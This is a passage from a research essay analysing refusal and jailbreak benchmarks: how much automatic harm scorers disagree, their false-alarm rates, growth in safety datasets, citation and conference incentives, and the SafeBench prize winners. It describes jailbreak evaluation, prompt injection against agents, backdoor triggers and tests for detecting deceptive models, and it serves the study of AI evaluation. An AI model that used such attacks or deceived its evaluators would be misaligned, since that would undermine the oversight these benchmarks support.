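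The HarmBench classifier's result is harder to reconcile with the earlier experiment, where it came close to the best scorers. The results probably differ partly because the two teams asked people different questions. Souly and colleagues' raters judged how useful a response was, while Xie and colleagues labeled whether it had substantial content that helped with the request. The tuned scorers also had an advantage in the later test because they had been trained on the same team's labels for the same 440 requests. Their high scores show that a small model can learn one team's definition very well, but not that it would match another team's.

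### Same responses, different scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much the choice of scorer matters compared with the choice of prompts. They took five benchmarks whose categories of harm all come from major developers' usage policies, and separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer. They ran 13 open models on all five prompt sets and applied every scorer to every set, giving 25 combinations for each model. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that response, so differences between scorers couldn't come from randomness in the models.

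Changing the scorer while keeping the prompts fixed gave a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points in the share of responses labeled unsafe, compared with 9.9 points for changing the prompts while keeping the scorer fixed. The difference isn't conclusive. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, with a p-value of 0.05, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. It is still awkward for the field, which has put so much effort into new prompt lists.

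When five scorers graded the same responses, ForbiddenQuestions' scorer, which uses an older, small judge model, labeled 97% of them unsafe, while JailbreakBench's labeled about 12% unsafe. The figures were about 45% for StrongREJECT's scorer, 35% for HarmEval's and 29% for HEx-PHI's, and a developer could truthfully report any of the five.

A uniformly harsh scorer might still rank models correctly, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared rankings. They left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it barely separated the models. Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination, and two models whose makers had removed their refusals stayed among the four least safe. In the middle of the table, where a score might be more useful to someone choosing a model, one model tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions.

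Agreement also depended on the type of harm. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models on fraud alone, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.842, but for privacy it was 0.290. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly reports that judges were better at identifying explicit harms such as violence than problems with advice in regulated fields such as finance. Both results suggest that automatic grading works best where the harm is easiest to recognize.

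Neither study used human labels as a standard, so they can show that scorers conflict but not which one is right. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's scorers also differ in judge model, instructions and cutoff, so their experiment can't show which of these to change to fix the problem.

### How well the best scorers do

Defenders of automatic grading can reply, with good evidence, that most of these failures come from bad scorers, and that structured rubrics and trained classifiers agree well with people. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six scorers on two sets of human-labeled responses to jailbreaks. One set had 400 responses, including refusals. The other had 330 and excluded refusals, so it contained more ambiguous cases. Five of the scorers need an LLM judge, and Mu used the same judge for all five so that differences between them would come from their methods.

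JADES, which breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and grades the answer to each, agreed with the human labels most often, matching 92.3% of them on the first set and 95.2% on the second. StrongREJECT's rubric matched 89.5% and 93.0%, and the HarmBench classifier matched 88.3% on the first set. The JADES paper introduced the first set, which could have favored its method, but the method also scored highest on the second.

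JailbreakBench's single yes-or-no verdict did worse. On the second set it matched people's judgments 85.5% of the time, but only 73 of the 330 responses were successful jailbreaks, so a scorer that called every response a failure would have matched 78%. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench's scorer flagged about 85 responses as successful, of which about 55 were real successes, and that it missed 18 others. Because many of the errors canceled out, it would have reported an attack success rate of 26%, close to the human figure of 22%, even though about a third of the responses it flagged were not successes.

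JailbreakBench's scorer was also the most stable of the five in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study when the prompts changed. Mu used a different judge model, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a scorer can be stable and still grade incorrectly.

Other recent checks also find agreement of around 85% to 93%. In *DailySafe* (2026), which tests safety in everyday conversations that include images, Claude Opus 5.5 matched a manual audit on 269 of 300 safety decisions, or 89.7%. *SoSBench* (2025), on hazardous requests in six scientific fields, compared word matching, classifiers and LLM judges with human labels. A GPT-5 judge was the most accurate, at 85.2%. People also disagree with one another, so scorer errors don't explain all of the remaining gap.

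However, an overall agreement rate can hide a serious error. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two people labeled 200 responses without seeing the verdicts of the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which had called half of them unsafe and half safe. Their labels matched 99 of the 100 unsafe verdicts but only 87 of the 100 safe ones, for an overall agreement rate of 93%. The paper concludes that its harm figures are mild underestimates.

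How far the judge undercounts unsafe responses depends on how many responses it labels safe. Suppose it grades 1,000 responses, labels 100 of them unsafe and makes errors at the same rates. About 99 of those 100 are unsafe, but so are 13% of the other 900, or another 117. The true total is about 216, more than twice the judge's count.

False alarms inflate the measured rate of harmful answers. JADES had the lowest false-alarm rate in Mu's comparison, at 5.8% on the first set. Earlier, GPT-6-Luna gave harmful answers to 2.7% of explicitly harmful requests. For 1,000 such requests, that would be 27 harmful answers and 973 harmless responses. A scorer with JADES's false-alarm rate would flag about 56 of the harmless responses. If it also caught all 27 harmful answers, it would report a harmful-answer rate of about 8%. The error on an ordinary refusal benchmark may be smaller, because plain refusals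 are easier to grade than responses to jailbreaks. But as models give fewer harmful answers, even a good scorer's false alarms can outnumber them.

Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. Researchers often count a jailbreak as successful if the scorer flags any one of many responses. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless responses is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Nguyen and colleagues sent a model the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak. The word list flagged at least one response as a success for every request, the classifier for 80% of requests and the LLM judge for 50%. From their own informal reading of the responses, the researchers put the figure at about 42%.

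*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the most pessimistic evidence. It collected 6,642 human labels for four open models' responses to plain requests and four kinds of attack. It then tested four trained judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Average accuracy was in the fifties, when guessing would give 50%. Having several judges vote didn't fix this, and on some requests the judges were nearly unanimous but wrong.

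The unusual way the researchers selected responses may explain why this result seems to contradict Mu's. To save money, they asked people to label only responses that StrongREJECT's small tuned model had already flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of these harmful, or 22% (the text gives that percentage for the harmless ones, apparently by mistake). The sample therefore left out nearly all the easy refusals and consisted largely of responses that one scorer had already misjudged. Some came from an attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a scorer many chances to make a mistake.

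*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that judges can be nearly useless on the responses that decide whether an attack worked, but not that they are no better than chance on an ordinary refusal benchmark. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. The reply about good scorers is therefore mostly right for plain requests about familiar harms, but much weaker for ranking jailbreaks, which was the purpose of several of these benchmarks.

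### The price of a correct number

Automatic grading was cheap from the start because the word list that Zou and colleagues used to detect refusals in 2023 was free. Anyone with a set of prompts could use it to publish a percentage, though that percentage was often badly wrong for jailbreaks. The better scorers of 2024 gave roughly correct percentages for plain requests and were nearly as cheap to use, but only because their makers had first paid for human labels or produced them themselves.

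Checking a scorer on new responses isn't very expensive either. Having three people label 200 responses, at a minute per label, takes 10 hours and would cost about $220 at Souly and colleagues' rate. If the scorer agreed with people 93% of the time, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to identify a useless scorer, but not to separate two models whose harm rates differ by a point or two. The check also needs repeating when the judge model changes or a new attack produces a new kind of response.

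Grading costs much more for the most dangerous subjects. A general rater can recognize a refusal in virology, but probably can't tell a working protocol from a plausible wrong one in a minute. Grading such responses correctly takes the kind of specialist who wrote the prompts for BioTIER. The second part of the claim, that binary outcomes were cheap to grade, therefore holds better for whether the model refused than for whether it gave dangerous help.

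One proposed remedy is to choose a benchmark's requests by how easy they are to grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a smaller set of the 41 requests, out of 100 tested, that judges graded most reliably, which raised average accuracy to 70%. This is a reasonable way to get cleaner measurements, but accuracy also varied by type of harm, and the paper warns that evaluations may already favor harms that are easy for judges to classify over subtler or more serious ones.

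## Counts of safety datasets, their designs and their citations

Researchers released 102 open datasets on language-model safety in 2023 and 2024, compared with 42 in all earlier years. These figures come from *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), a review of 144 datasets by a team that includes three of XSTest's authors. (The HELM Safety team's figure of 102 benchmarks since 2018 covers different years.) Such counts show the size of the growth and how researchers produced it, but they are less useful for working out how much of it was about refusal or what the researchers hoped to gain.

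### Growth since 2018

Röttger and colleagues began with 44 datasets they already knew about, which they listed on a website in January 2024. They advertised the site on Twitter and Reddit, and other researchers suggested 51 more. They then searched the reference lists of the papers behind those 95 datasets, and of the papers behind each new dataset they found, which added another 49. They kept only text datasets that anyone could download and that dealt explicitly with safety. They defined safety broadly, including social bias, toxic language, flattery of users and moral values as well as harmful requests.

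They chose this method because keyword searches returned thousands of results and still missed relevant datasets whose papers never mention safety. But it favors datasets that someone in the field had already noticed, and it probably undercounts the newest ones, since a reference list can only include work that already exists.

The review found 9 datasets from 2018 to 2020, 16 from 2021, 17 from 2022, 43 from 2023 and 59 from 2024, up to a mid-December cutoff. The 2024 total includes some earlier work because the team dated each paper by its most recent version. XSTest, SimpleSafetyTests and Do-Not-Answer are listed under 2024 but first appeared in 2023. The jump after ChatGPT's launch was therefore probably larger than in these counts, and the growth in 2024 smaller.

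The timing fits two explanations equally well. ChatGPT made unsafe responses a public concern, which gave researchers a better reason to test for them. Models of the same generation could also write test prompts, which lowered the cost of producing tests. Both changes came at about the same time, so we can't tell from the number of datasets per year how much each contributed.

The rest of the field was growing too. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) count nearly 50,000 papers on language-model safety in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. That number may be inflated, since most of the 37,100 results from their search for papers on hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) mentioned it only as background. Even so, 102 datasets are a tiny part of that output. Neither study compares how fast datasets and other safety papers multiplied, so neither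 can show that datasets were unusually attractive to researchers.

### How much of it was about refusal

Röttger and colleagues sorted the datasets by purpose, putting 53 under broad safety, 33 under social bias, 25 under one narrow aspect of safety, 23 under moral and social values, and 10 under "other". Bias was the main subject at first, accounting for 14 of the 25 datasets from 2018 to 2021. There is no category for refusal. The closest count is of 13 datasets since August 2023 that use jailbreaks or similar adversarial prompts, but it leaves out plain lists of harmful requests such as SimpleSafetyTests.

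Judging by their names, a rough minimum of 15 of the 144 datasets test refusal. Twelve are well-known refusal benchmarks or prompt sets: AdvBench, SimpleSafetyTests, XSTest, Do-Not-Answer, StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench, HEx-PHI, MaliciousInstruct and ForbiddenQuestions. The other three, ArabicAdvBench, HindiXSTest and SGXSTest, are evidently adaptations of older ones. The review dates all 15 to 2023 or 2024, so refusal benchmarks made up at least 15% of the datasets from those two years. The maximum is much less certain. Datasets under broad and narrow safety make up 54% of the 144, but they include tests of flattery and common-sense physical safety, so the share that tests refusal must be lower.

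*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 AI benchmarks, including a refusal group that contains HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, XSTest and two parts of SG-Bench. The study was designed to check whether benchmarks with similar aims measure the same thing, so the size of this group isn't an estimate of refusal's share of the field.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a more recent count, covers safety papers instead of datasets and divides them by subject and year. In 2020, 55.9% of the papers were about interpretability (attempts to understand what happens inside a model), and 18% were about robustness, defense, capability control or threat modeling. By 2025, interpretability had fallen to 32.5% and the other group had risen to 60%. The paper links this shift to the spread of chat models, which brought more red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), alignment training and safeguards.

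Most research on refusal and jailbreaks probably belongs in that 60%, but so does a lot of other work. In an earlier literature review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), "adversarial" and "attack" were already among the most prominent terms, alongside those from safe reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error. *Whose Safety?* warns that shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers, and its percentages for 2020, the starting year, fit a total of only 34. Interpretability's share fell, but the number of interpretability papers may still have grown because the field became much larger.

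None of these figures covers refusal alone. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used an automated classifier to identify 2,328 safety papers and published its reasoning for each one. Searching those records for papers on refusal and jailbreaks could give a better estimate. The evidence so far shows that refusal was a substantial part of safety testing, but not that it displaced other questions.

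### Who or what wrote the datasets

Cheap text generation does not explain the boom, because most of the new datasets are not machine-written. In 21 of the 102 datasets since 2023, a language model, most often a version of GPT-3.5, generated all the prompts or multiple-choice questions. Across all years, people wrote 70 of the 144 datasets by hand, and most of those people were the papers' own authors.

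Handwriting a dataset can still be cheap if the dataset is small, and the smallest in the review has 40 prompts. Datasets of up to 1,000 entries tended to be narrow, handwritten tests, while those with at least 100,000 tended to come from templates or models. HolisticBias, a test of social bias, combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people to make 459,800 test cases. Templates are most common in bias research, where 16 of the 33 datasets use them.

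Reuse is better evidence that building datasets got cheaper. In 2023, 10 of the 43 new datasets took some or all of their entries from older ones. In 2024, 34 of 59 did, including 10 made entirely from older entries. The number of datasets made entirely from new material fell from 33 to 25, while the total rose by 16. The review's 2024 total includes the three 2023 benchmarks, which consisted of new prompts, so moving them to 2023 would make the fall larger.

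Röttger and colleagues interpret the increase in reuse as a sign of a maturing field. That is reasonable, since researchers in a mature field should build on earlier work, and some datasets that reuse material, such as StrongREJECT, still consist mostly of new prompts. But all of the growth between 2023 and 2024 came from datasets that borrowed at least some of their material. This fits the claim about cost better than the amount of machine-written text does.

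The gaps in the collection also fit the cost explanation. Very few datasets contain natural conversations with real users, which are harder to collect than invented prompts and raise privacy problems. Of the 144 datasets, 113 are only in English. Röttger and colleagues note that jailbreak tests may reflect how sophisticated attackers behave but don't cover vulnerable users who have no bad intentions. These gaps would be surprising if researchers had chosen what to test only by potential harm. Cost isn't the only possible reason, though. Sixteen of the 20 organizations that published the most datasets are in the United States, and researchers naturally start with the language they work in.

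### Designs that are easy to score

Yu and colleagues reviewed the design of 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on binary results. They searched major machine-learning, language-processing and fairness conferences, along with preprints, for papers with "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "adversarial" in the title or abstract. After discarding irrelevant papers, they coded the rest in batches. They stopped finding new patterns after about 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure.

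This method finds the range of designs well but their exact frequencies less reliably, because the team stopped when they had learned enough rather than when they had covered everything. They say the counts indicate trends and aren't precise. The sample also extends well beyond language models, with one benchmark on fairness in medical AI and another on video of road accidents, so its percentages don't describe refusal benchmarks alone.

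Its best-known result is that 170 of the 210 benchmarks, or 81%, test only predefined known risks. These are harms that researchers have already documented, tested with inputs chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 test for risks that people expect but don't yet understand well, and 2 look for unforeseen behavior. The remaining 5 deal with problems familiar in other areas of machine learning that safety tests tend to overlook.

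Two authors practiced labeling on ten benchmarks and discussed their disagreements. The whole team then divided up the work, and a second author checked each set of labels. Some labels are still debatable. For example, the team put JailbreakBench among the known risks and HarmBench among the poorly understood ones, although both test attacks using a list of harmful behaviors written in advance.

The review also found that 186 of the benchmarks use fixed data and 143 use a single question and response instead of a longer conversation. These choices keep a test cheap and repeatable, but they also have a scientific purpose, because two models' scores are easier to compare if both models responded to the same prompts. Yu and colleagues note that computer scientists have traditionally built benchmarks from fixed test sets for this reason, and safety researchers may have copied the format. Without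 a comparison group of other AI benchmarks, the review can't show that ease of measurement affected safety research more than the rest of the field.

Severity is central to importance, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between more and less serious harms, and only 14 of those give a principled basis for the distinction. In the other 174, minor and catastrophic failures can count the same. This suggests that designers often left considerations of harm out of the scoring, though they may have considered importance when choosing topics. SimpleSafetyTests, for instance, selected its five areas of harm partly by severity but has no severity scale in its scoring.

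### Where the datasets appeared and who used them

Most of the datasets in the *SafetyPrompts* review passed peer review. Computational linguistics conferences published 68 of the 144, including 30 at EMNLP and 27 at ACL, the field's main meetings. Another 33 appeared at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. (The review gives this as 19.7%, but 33 of 144 is 22.9%.) Only 28 were available just as preprints, and 4 just through blog posts. Academic and nonprofit researchers produced 69 without industry co-authors, and companies produced 30 on their own.

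So conferences were willing to publish safety datasets, and most of the people who built them worked where publications matter for careers. But the review includes no rejected papers, so it can't show whether conferences accepted dataset papers at a higher rate than other submissions. If the rates were the same, the chance of publication gave researchers no special reason to write dataset papers.

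AI companies made little use of open safety datasets, at least at first. Röttger and colleagues examined the 50 highest-ranked models as of July 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of responses. These models came from 29 releases. Developers reported quantitative safety results for 16 releases, 13 of which were tested on at least one open dataset. They reported none for the other 13 releases, including GPT-4o.

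The 29 releases used only 14 open safety datasets. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, was the most popular and appeared in 8 releases. BBQ, a test of social bias in answering questions, appeared in 6, and no other dataset appeared in more than 3. Neither TruthfulQA nor BBQ is a refusal benchmark, and developers often presented TruthfulQA as a test of capability rather than safety. Anthropic did report results on XSTest, a refusal benchmark, for Claude 3.5. The five most popular datasets dated from 2020 or 2022, before most of the growth.

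Refusal benchmarks did better in benchmark suites. Nine popular suites used 26 of the datasets between them. XSTest and Do-Not-Answer each appeared in three suites, as did BBQ, but 17 of the 26 datasets appeared in only one.

By mid-2024 researchers had produced well over 100 safety datasets, but leading developers reported results on about a tenth of them. This is evidence against the idea that developers' demand for open tests drove the growth in their number. Developers may still have been interested in refusal, since 11 of the 16 releases with safety results used private test data that may have measured it.

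### Do benchmarks earn more citations?

Chu and colleagues tested whether benchmark papers get more recognition than other papers on the same subjects, as might be expected if researchers built benchmarks to gain recognition. They covered three subjects: jailbreaks, hallucination and prompt injection, in which an attacker misleads a model by adding text to its input. They searched two databases of academic papers for benchmarks from ChatGPT's launch to November 1, 2024, and removed surveys and irrelevant results by hand, which left 31 papers, 12 of them on jailbreaks. They compared these with 382 other papers, 246 of them on jailbreaks, from four reading lists that researchers maintain on GitHub.

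The two jailbreak totals work out to about 20 other jailbreak papers for each jailbreak benchmark, so most researchers on the subject weren't building benchmarks. But many of the papers on attacks and defenses would have needed one, which gave benchmark builders a large potential audience.

Chu and colleagues measured recognition by citations and by GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. They also calculated density, the number of citations or stars per day since release, because older papers have had more time to collect both. Their main statistic, Cliff's delta, compares every benchmark with every non-benchmark paper. It is the share of pairs in which the benchmark is ahead minus the share in which it is behind. The table gives this as the chance that a randomly chosen benchmark is ahead of a randomly chosen non-benchmark paper, counting ties as half,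 so 50% means no advantage.

| Measure | Chance that the benchmark is ahead | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | 67% | 58% to 77% | 0.004 |
| GitHub stars per day | 65% | 55% to 75% | 0.012 |
| Citations | 57% | 47% to 66% | 0.237 |
| Citations per day | 56% | 46% to 66% | 0.309 |
| Number of scientific fields citing the paper | 53% | 43% to 62% | 0.632 |

Benchmarks were significantly ahead in stars but not in citations. This is evidence against the simplest version of the citation motive, in which researchers build benchmarks because benchmarks get cited more. The averages fit that version even less well, since benchmark papers received 0.095 citations a day (about 35 a year) and the others received 0.114 (about 42 a year). However, a few very highly cited papers can raise an average without much affecting the pairwise comparison.

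This result is weaker evidence against a citation advantage than it may seem. Chu and colleagues conclude that any real difference is small, because their sample gave them an 88% chance of detecting a medium-sized one. But their interval for citations per day includes an advantage of up to 66%, about as large as the one they found for stars. They also drew the comparison papers from lists of notable work, and they acknowledge that benchmarks would look more influential next to average papers, which are what most researchers would otherwise have written.

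Combining the three subjects may also hide a difference between them. Jailbreak benchmarks received more citations per day on average than other jailbreak papers, whereas hallucination benchmarks received far fewer than other hallucination papers. The team didn't test jailbreak papers separately because there were only 12 jailbreak benchmarks. The way the study classified papers further complicates the comparison. AdvBench, probably the most influential prompt set in the field, came from a paper about an attack. That paper isn't a benchmark by the study's criteria, so any citations it earned for its prompts wouldn't count in favor of benchmarks.

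Among the 31 benchmarks, those with more prominent authors tended to be cited more often. Chu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between citations per day and the highest h-index on each team (a researcher with an h-index of 40 has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each). They also spent more than 220 hours trying to run the benchmarks' code. Papers whose code ran had significantly more citations per day than papers with no accessible code (p = 0.004). Standard measures of code quality, such as how easy a program is to maintain, had no significant relationship with citations.

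Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without changes, and getting one to work took about two hours on average. Chu and colleagues blame academic incentives. New contributions earn good reviews and citations, while the people who later have to fix the code, often junior researchers, have little influence over what gets rewarded. This plausibly explains why benchmark code is poor, and it implies that publishing a benchmark can take less work than making a good one. But it doesn't explain why researchers chose to build benchmarks.

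The correlations can't show why researchers decided to build the benchmarks either. Prominent authors may get more citations because people already know their names, because their work is better, or both, and Chu and colleagues say that they can't separate these causes. An important benchmark would also attract citations even if its authors weren't seeking them. Because citations come after publication, they can't have influenced the decision to build a benchmark, but the number its authors expected could have.

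The comparison also leaves out effort. Suppose a benchmark takes three months and a new defense takes six, and each earns 35 citations a year. The benchmark then earns twice as many citations per month of work. A researcher who cared only about citations would build benchmarks, yet the study would find no difference between the two papers. The result is therefore evidence against a citation premium per paper, but it does not rule out that researchers favor benchmarks because they earn the same citations for less work.

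Chu and colleagues asked 42 researchers with experience in language-model safety whether benchmarks or other papers have more influence on average. Seventeen chose benchmarks, 21 chose other papers and 4 weren't sure. The answers show no sign of a general belief that building a benchmark is the best way to be noticed, though the respondents were a small group of volunteers and weren't asked about their own motives.

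## What conferences and prize funds rewarded

A researcher with a new benchmark in 2024 could submit it to a conference track created for such papers and enter it for a share of $250,000 in prizes. Conference rules and prize announcements are good evidence of what authors stood to gain, but they can't show that anyone chose a topic for the reward.

### The NeurIPS track

In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, opened a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. Its first chairs, Vanschoren and Yeung, wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* that the conference gave researchers too few incentives to do this work. Fewer than five accepted papers a year had proposed new datasets. Researchers tended to test their methods on a handful of popular datasets, because good results on those helped get a paper accepted. The chairs also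 blamed review rules designed for papers on algorithms, such as the rule that reviewers normally don't know who wrote a paper, which is hard to follow when the dataset is already on its authors' website.

The organizers therefore created this reward on purpose, expecting researchers to respond to it. But it covered all of machine learning and came more than a year before ChatGPT, so concern about refusal can't have been the reason.

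The response was large. Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*, reported 484 submissions and 174 acceptances in the first year. About 80% of the accepted papers introduced a new dataset, though many of these would presumably have gone to other conferences if the track hadn't existed. According to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), submissions reached 987 in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. (Another NeurIPS post says they doubled every year through 2024, but doubling from 484 would have given 1,936 by 2023, about twice the real figure.)

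Benchmark papers also gained status, because on a CV they now look like any other NeurIPS paper. NeurIPS published the 2021 papers in separate proceedings, but since 2022 it has published benchmark papers in its main proceedings, according to its *Datasets and Benchmarks* page.

It became harder to get a benchmark paper accepted, however. The acceptance rate fell from 36% in 2021 to 25.3% in 2024, when the main program accepted 25.8%, so benchmark papers did not have better odds than other submissions at that conference that year. A benchmark could still be the better choice if it took less work. The 2025 chairs noticed that reviewers gave dataset papers higher scores than other papers, and thought one reason was that a dataset is less often technically wrong. They therefore had senior reviewers also rank the papers, so that decisions didn't rest on the scores alone.

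The track rewarded benchmarks on any subject, and safety was a small part of it. In 2024 it accepted about 460 papers, or 25.3% of submissions, whereas Röttger and colleagues found only 33 safety datasets at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML combined, across all years. From 2023 to 2024, submissions to the track rose by 84%, while the number of new safety datasets in their review rose by 37%. Submissions and released datasets aren't the same thing, but these figures give no sign that safety datasets were growing faster than datasets in general. The track helps explain why researchers wrote benchmarks, but not why so many were about refusal.

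### What reviewers had to check

In the first year of its Datasets and Benchmarks track, NeurIPS (2021) told reviewers to consider a submission's utility, quality, documentation, accessibility and ethics. Benchmark authors also had to make their results easy to reproduce. The criteria didn't explicitly ask for evidence of validity, although reviewers could have raised it under "quality". Reproducible results can still be invalid. Grading with a word list gives the same score every time, but it ranked jailbreaks roughly backwards in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

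The 2025 rules mainly tightened requirements that are easy to verify. NeurIPS (2025) required authors to put new data on a suitable hosting site, supply working code and describe the data in a machine-readable format. Importance was harder to check, and the chairs called a dataset's merit highly subjective, since one that fills a gap in a small field might be as valuable as one on a popular problem. When NeurIPS surveyed participants after that year's conference cycle, some authors complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about real-world impact, and 11% of the 155 reviewers who replied said they had judged papers without looking at the datasets directly.

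In 2026 the track became Evaluations & Datasets. NeurIPS (2026) said it still welcomed new benchmarks "when scientifically justified", and its call for papers requires authors to state which claims their work supports, under what assumptions and with what limitations. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS asks whether a benchmark's tasks and items were chosen rigorously and whether its authors have dealt with saturation. It also tells reviewers to assess the validity of any metric or evaluation protocol a paper proposes, though the word "validity" doesn't appear in the criteria specific to benchmark papers. Together these rules come close to requiring evidence of construct validity, but by then refusal benchmarks had been multiplying for three years.

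The 2026 call also lists user studies. The 2021 and 2025 calls listed datasets, data generators, tools and audits, but not experiments with people. The 2025 list was explicitly incomplete, so NeurIPS hadn't ruled out uplift studies, but a researcher choosing between an uplift study and a prompt set would have found only the prompt set on the list. Researchers who use human participants must now also show that an ethics board or equivalent body approved the work and that they paid participants fairly. These requirements are sensible, but they don't apply to a team that only sends prompts to a model.

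The rules on access favor refusal benchmarks whose prompts can be made public. Reviewers must be able to get the data without asking the authors, and NeurIPS permits restricted access only as an exception, when the public good requires it. Authors may keep part of a test private, but the public part must be the main contribution (NeurIPS, 2026). These rules suit benchmarks such as StrongREJECT, whose authors chose prompts they could publish safely. A test about pandemic pathogens fits less easily because its questions may be sensitive, although it might qualify for the exception.

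### From preprint to conference

Researchers usually post a paper online as a preprint before a conference accepts it. The table gives the preprint month and conference month for six well-known refusal benchmarks, and the time between them.

| Benchmark | Preprint | Conference | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, Röttger and colleagues | August 2023 | NAACL, June 2024 | 10 |
| HarmBench | February 2024 | ICML, July 2024 | 5 |
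| StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues | February 2024 | NeurIPS track, December 2024 | 10 |
| JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues | April 2024 | NeurIPS track, December 2024 | 8 |
| OR-Bench | May 2024 | ICML, July 2025 | 14 |
| SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues | June 2024 | ICLR, April 2025 | 10 |

All six reached a major conference, but only two did so through the NeurIPS track. These six are well known partly because they reached major conferences, so they don't show how easily refusal benchmarks got published. One project could also appear more than once. Chao and colleagues presented JailbreakBench at an ICML workshop in July 2024, five months before it appeared at NeurIPS.

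The median wait between preprint and conference was ten months. Between StrongREJECT's preprint and its conference, Anthropic released Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta released Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1-preview. Researchers could keep a refusal benchmark current by sending the same prompts to each new model. Xie and colleagues estimated that grading a full set of SORRY-Bench responses with GPT-4o cost $3, so six more models would have added $18, plus the cost of generating the responses. Repeating an uplift study for six models would mean recruiting new participants each time.

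However, rerunning an old list of prompts doesn't usually make a new paper. It can add a row to a leaderboard, but the NeurIPS calls of 2021 and 2025 asked for analyses of existing systems on *novel* datasets. A team that wanted to publish therefore had a reason to write new prompts even when the old ones would have been adequate. The calls also covered audits of existing datasets from the start, so a paper could criticize AdvBench without replacing it. Still, 84% of the papers the track accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets. That figure is consistent with a preference for new lists, but without the same percentage for rejected papers, it doesn't show whether reviewers or authors had that preference.

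### SafeBench

Prize money for safety benchmarks predates most refusal benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety's *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* offered between $100,000 and $500,000 in total for ideas that could help reduce existential risk from AI, and didn't require entrants to build anything. The money was to come through the Future Fund, a philanthropy backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. A commenter on the announcement later wrote that the competition was cancelled, probably because it had lost its funding.

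The same nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, opened a second competition, SafeBench, on March 25, 2024, and accepted entries until February 25, 2025. It required benchmarks to clearly separate safety from general capabilities, to avoid encouraging progress in capabilities. By default, entrants had to make their code and data public. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, provided the $250,000 in prize money.

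The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly one hundred submissions to a competition for safety benchmarks. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be and how easy its measurements were to evaluate. *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, a directory of competitions, also lists fine-grained scores, appropriate difficulty and the inclusion of code as criteria. The judges were therefore supposed to reward both importance and measurability.

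They announced eight winners in April 2025.

| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Whether models can solve 40 professional-level hacking challenges |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether agents can do their work despite malicious instructions in the data they read |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How vulnerable models are to hidden triggers that an attacker has planted |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Whether agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in web applications |
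| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether jailbreaks work on models that accept images as well as text |
| Poser | $20,000 | Whether researchers can detect deceptive models from their internal workings |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What models know about themselves and their circumstances |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Whether models can find and correct mistakes in laboratory protocols |

Only JailBreakV is mainly about whether models refuse harmful requests, and it received 8% of the money. This is strong evidence that not every reward favored refusal lists, especially because three of the four judges named in the Center for AI Safety's announcement had helped to build well-known refusal benchmarks. Zico Kolter co-wrote the paper that introduced AdvBench, and Bo Li and Dan Hendrycks co-wrote HarmBench.

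Two of the first-prize winners show how different those subjects were. AgentDojo tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Its 97 tasks and 629 security cases measure whether the agent does what the user asked and whether an attacker can make it do something else. An agent that refused everything would be safe from the attacker but would fail all the user's tasks. Cybench measures hacking ability. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* describes it as an adaptation of professional hacking contests. A model that refused every challenge would score zero, so refusal only hides the ability that evaluators want to measure. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and Anthropic have used Cybench to test advanced models.

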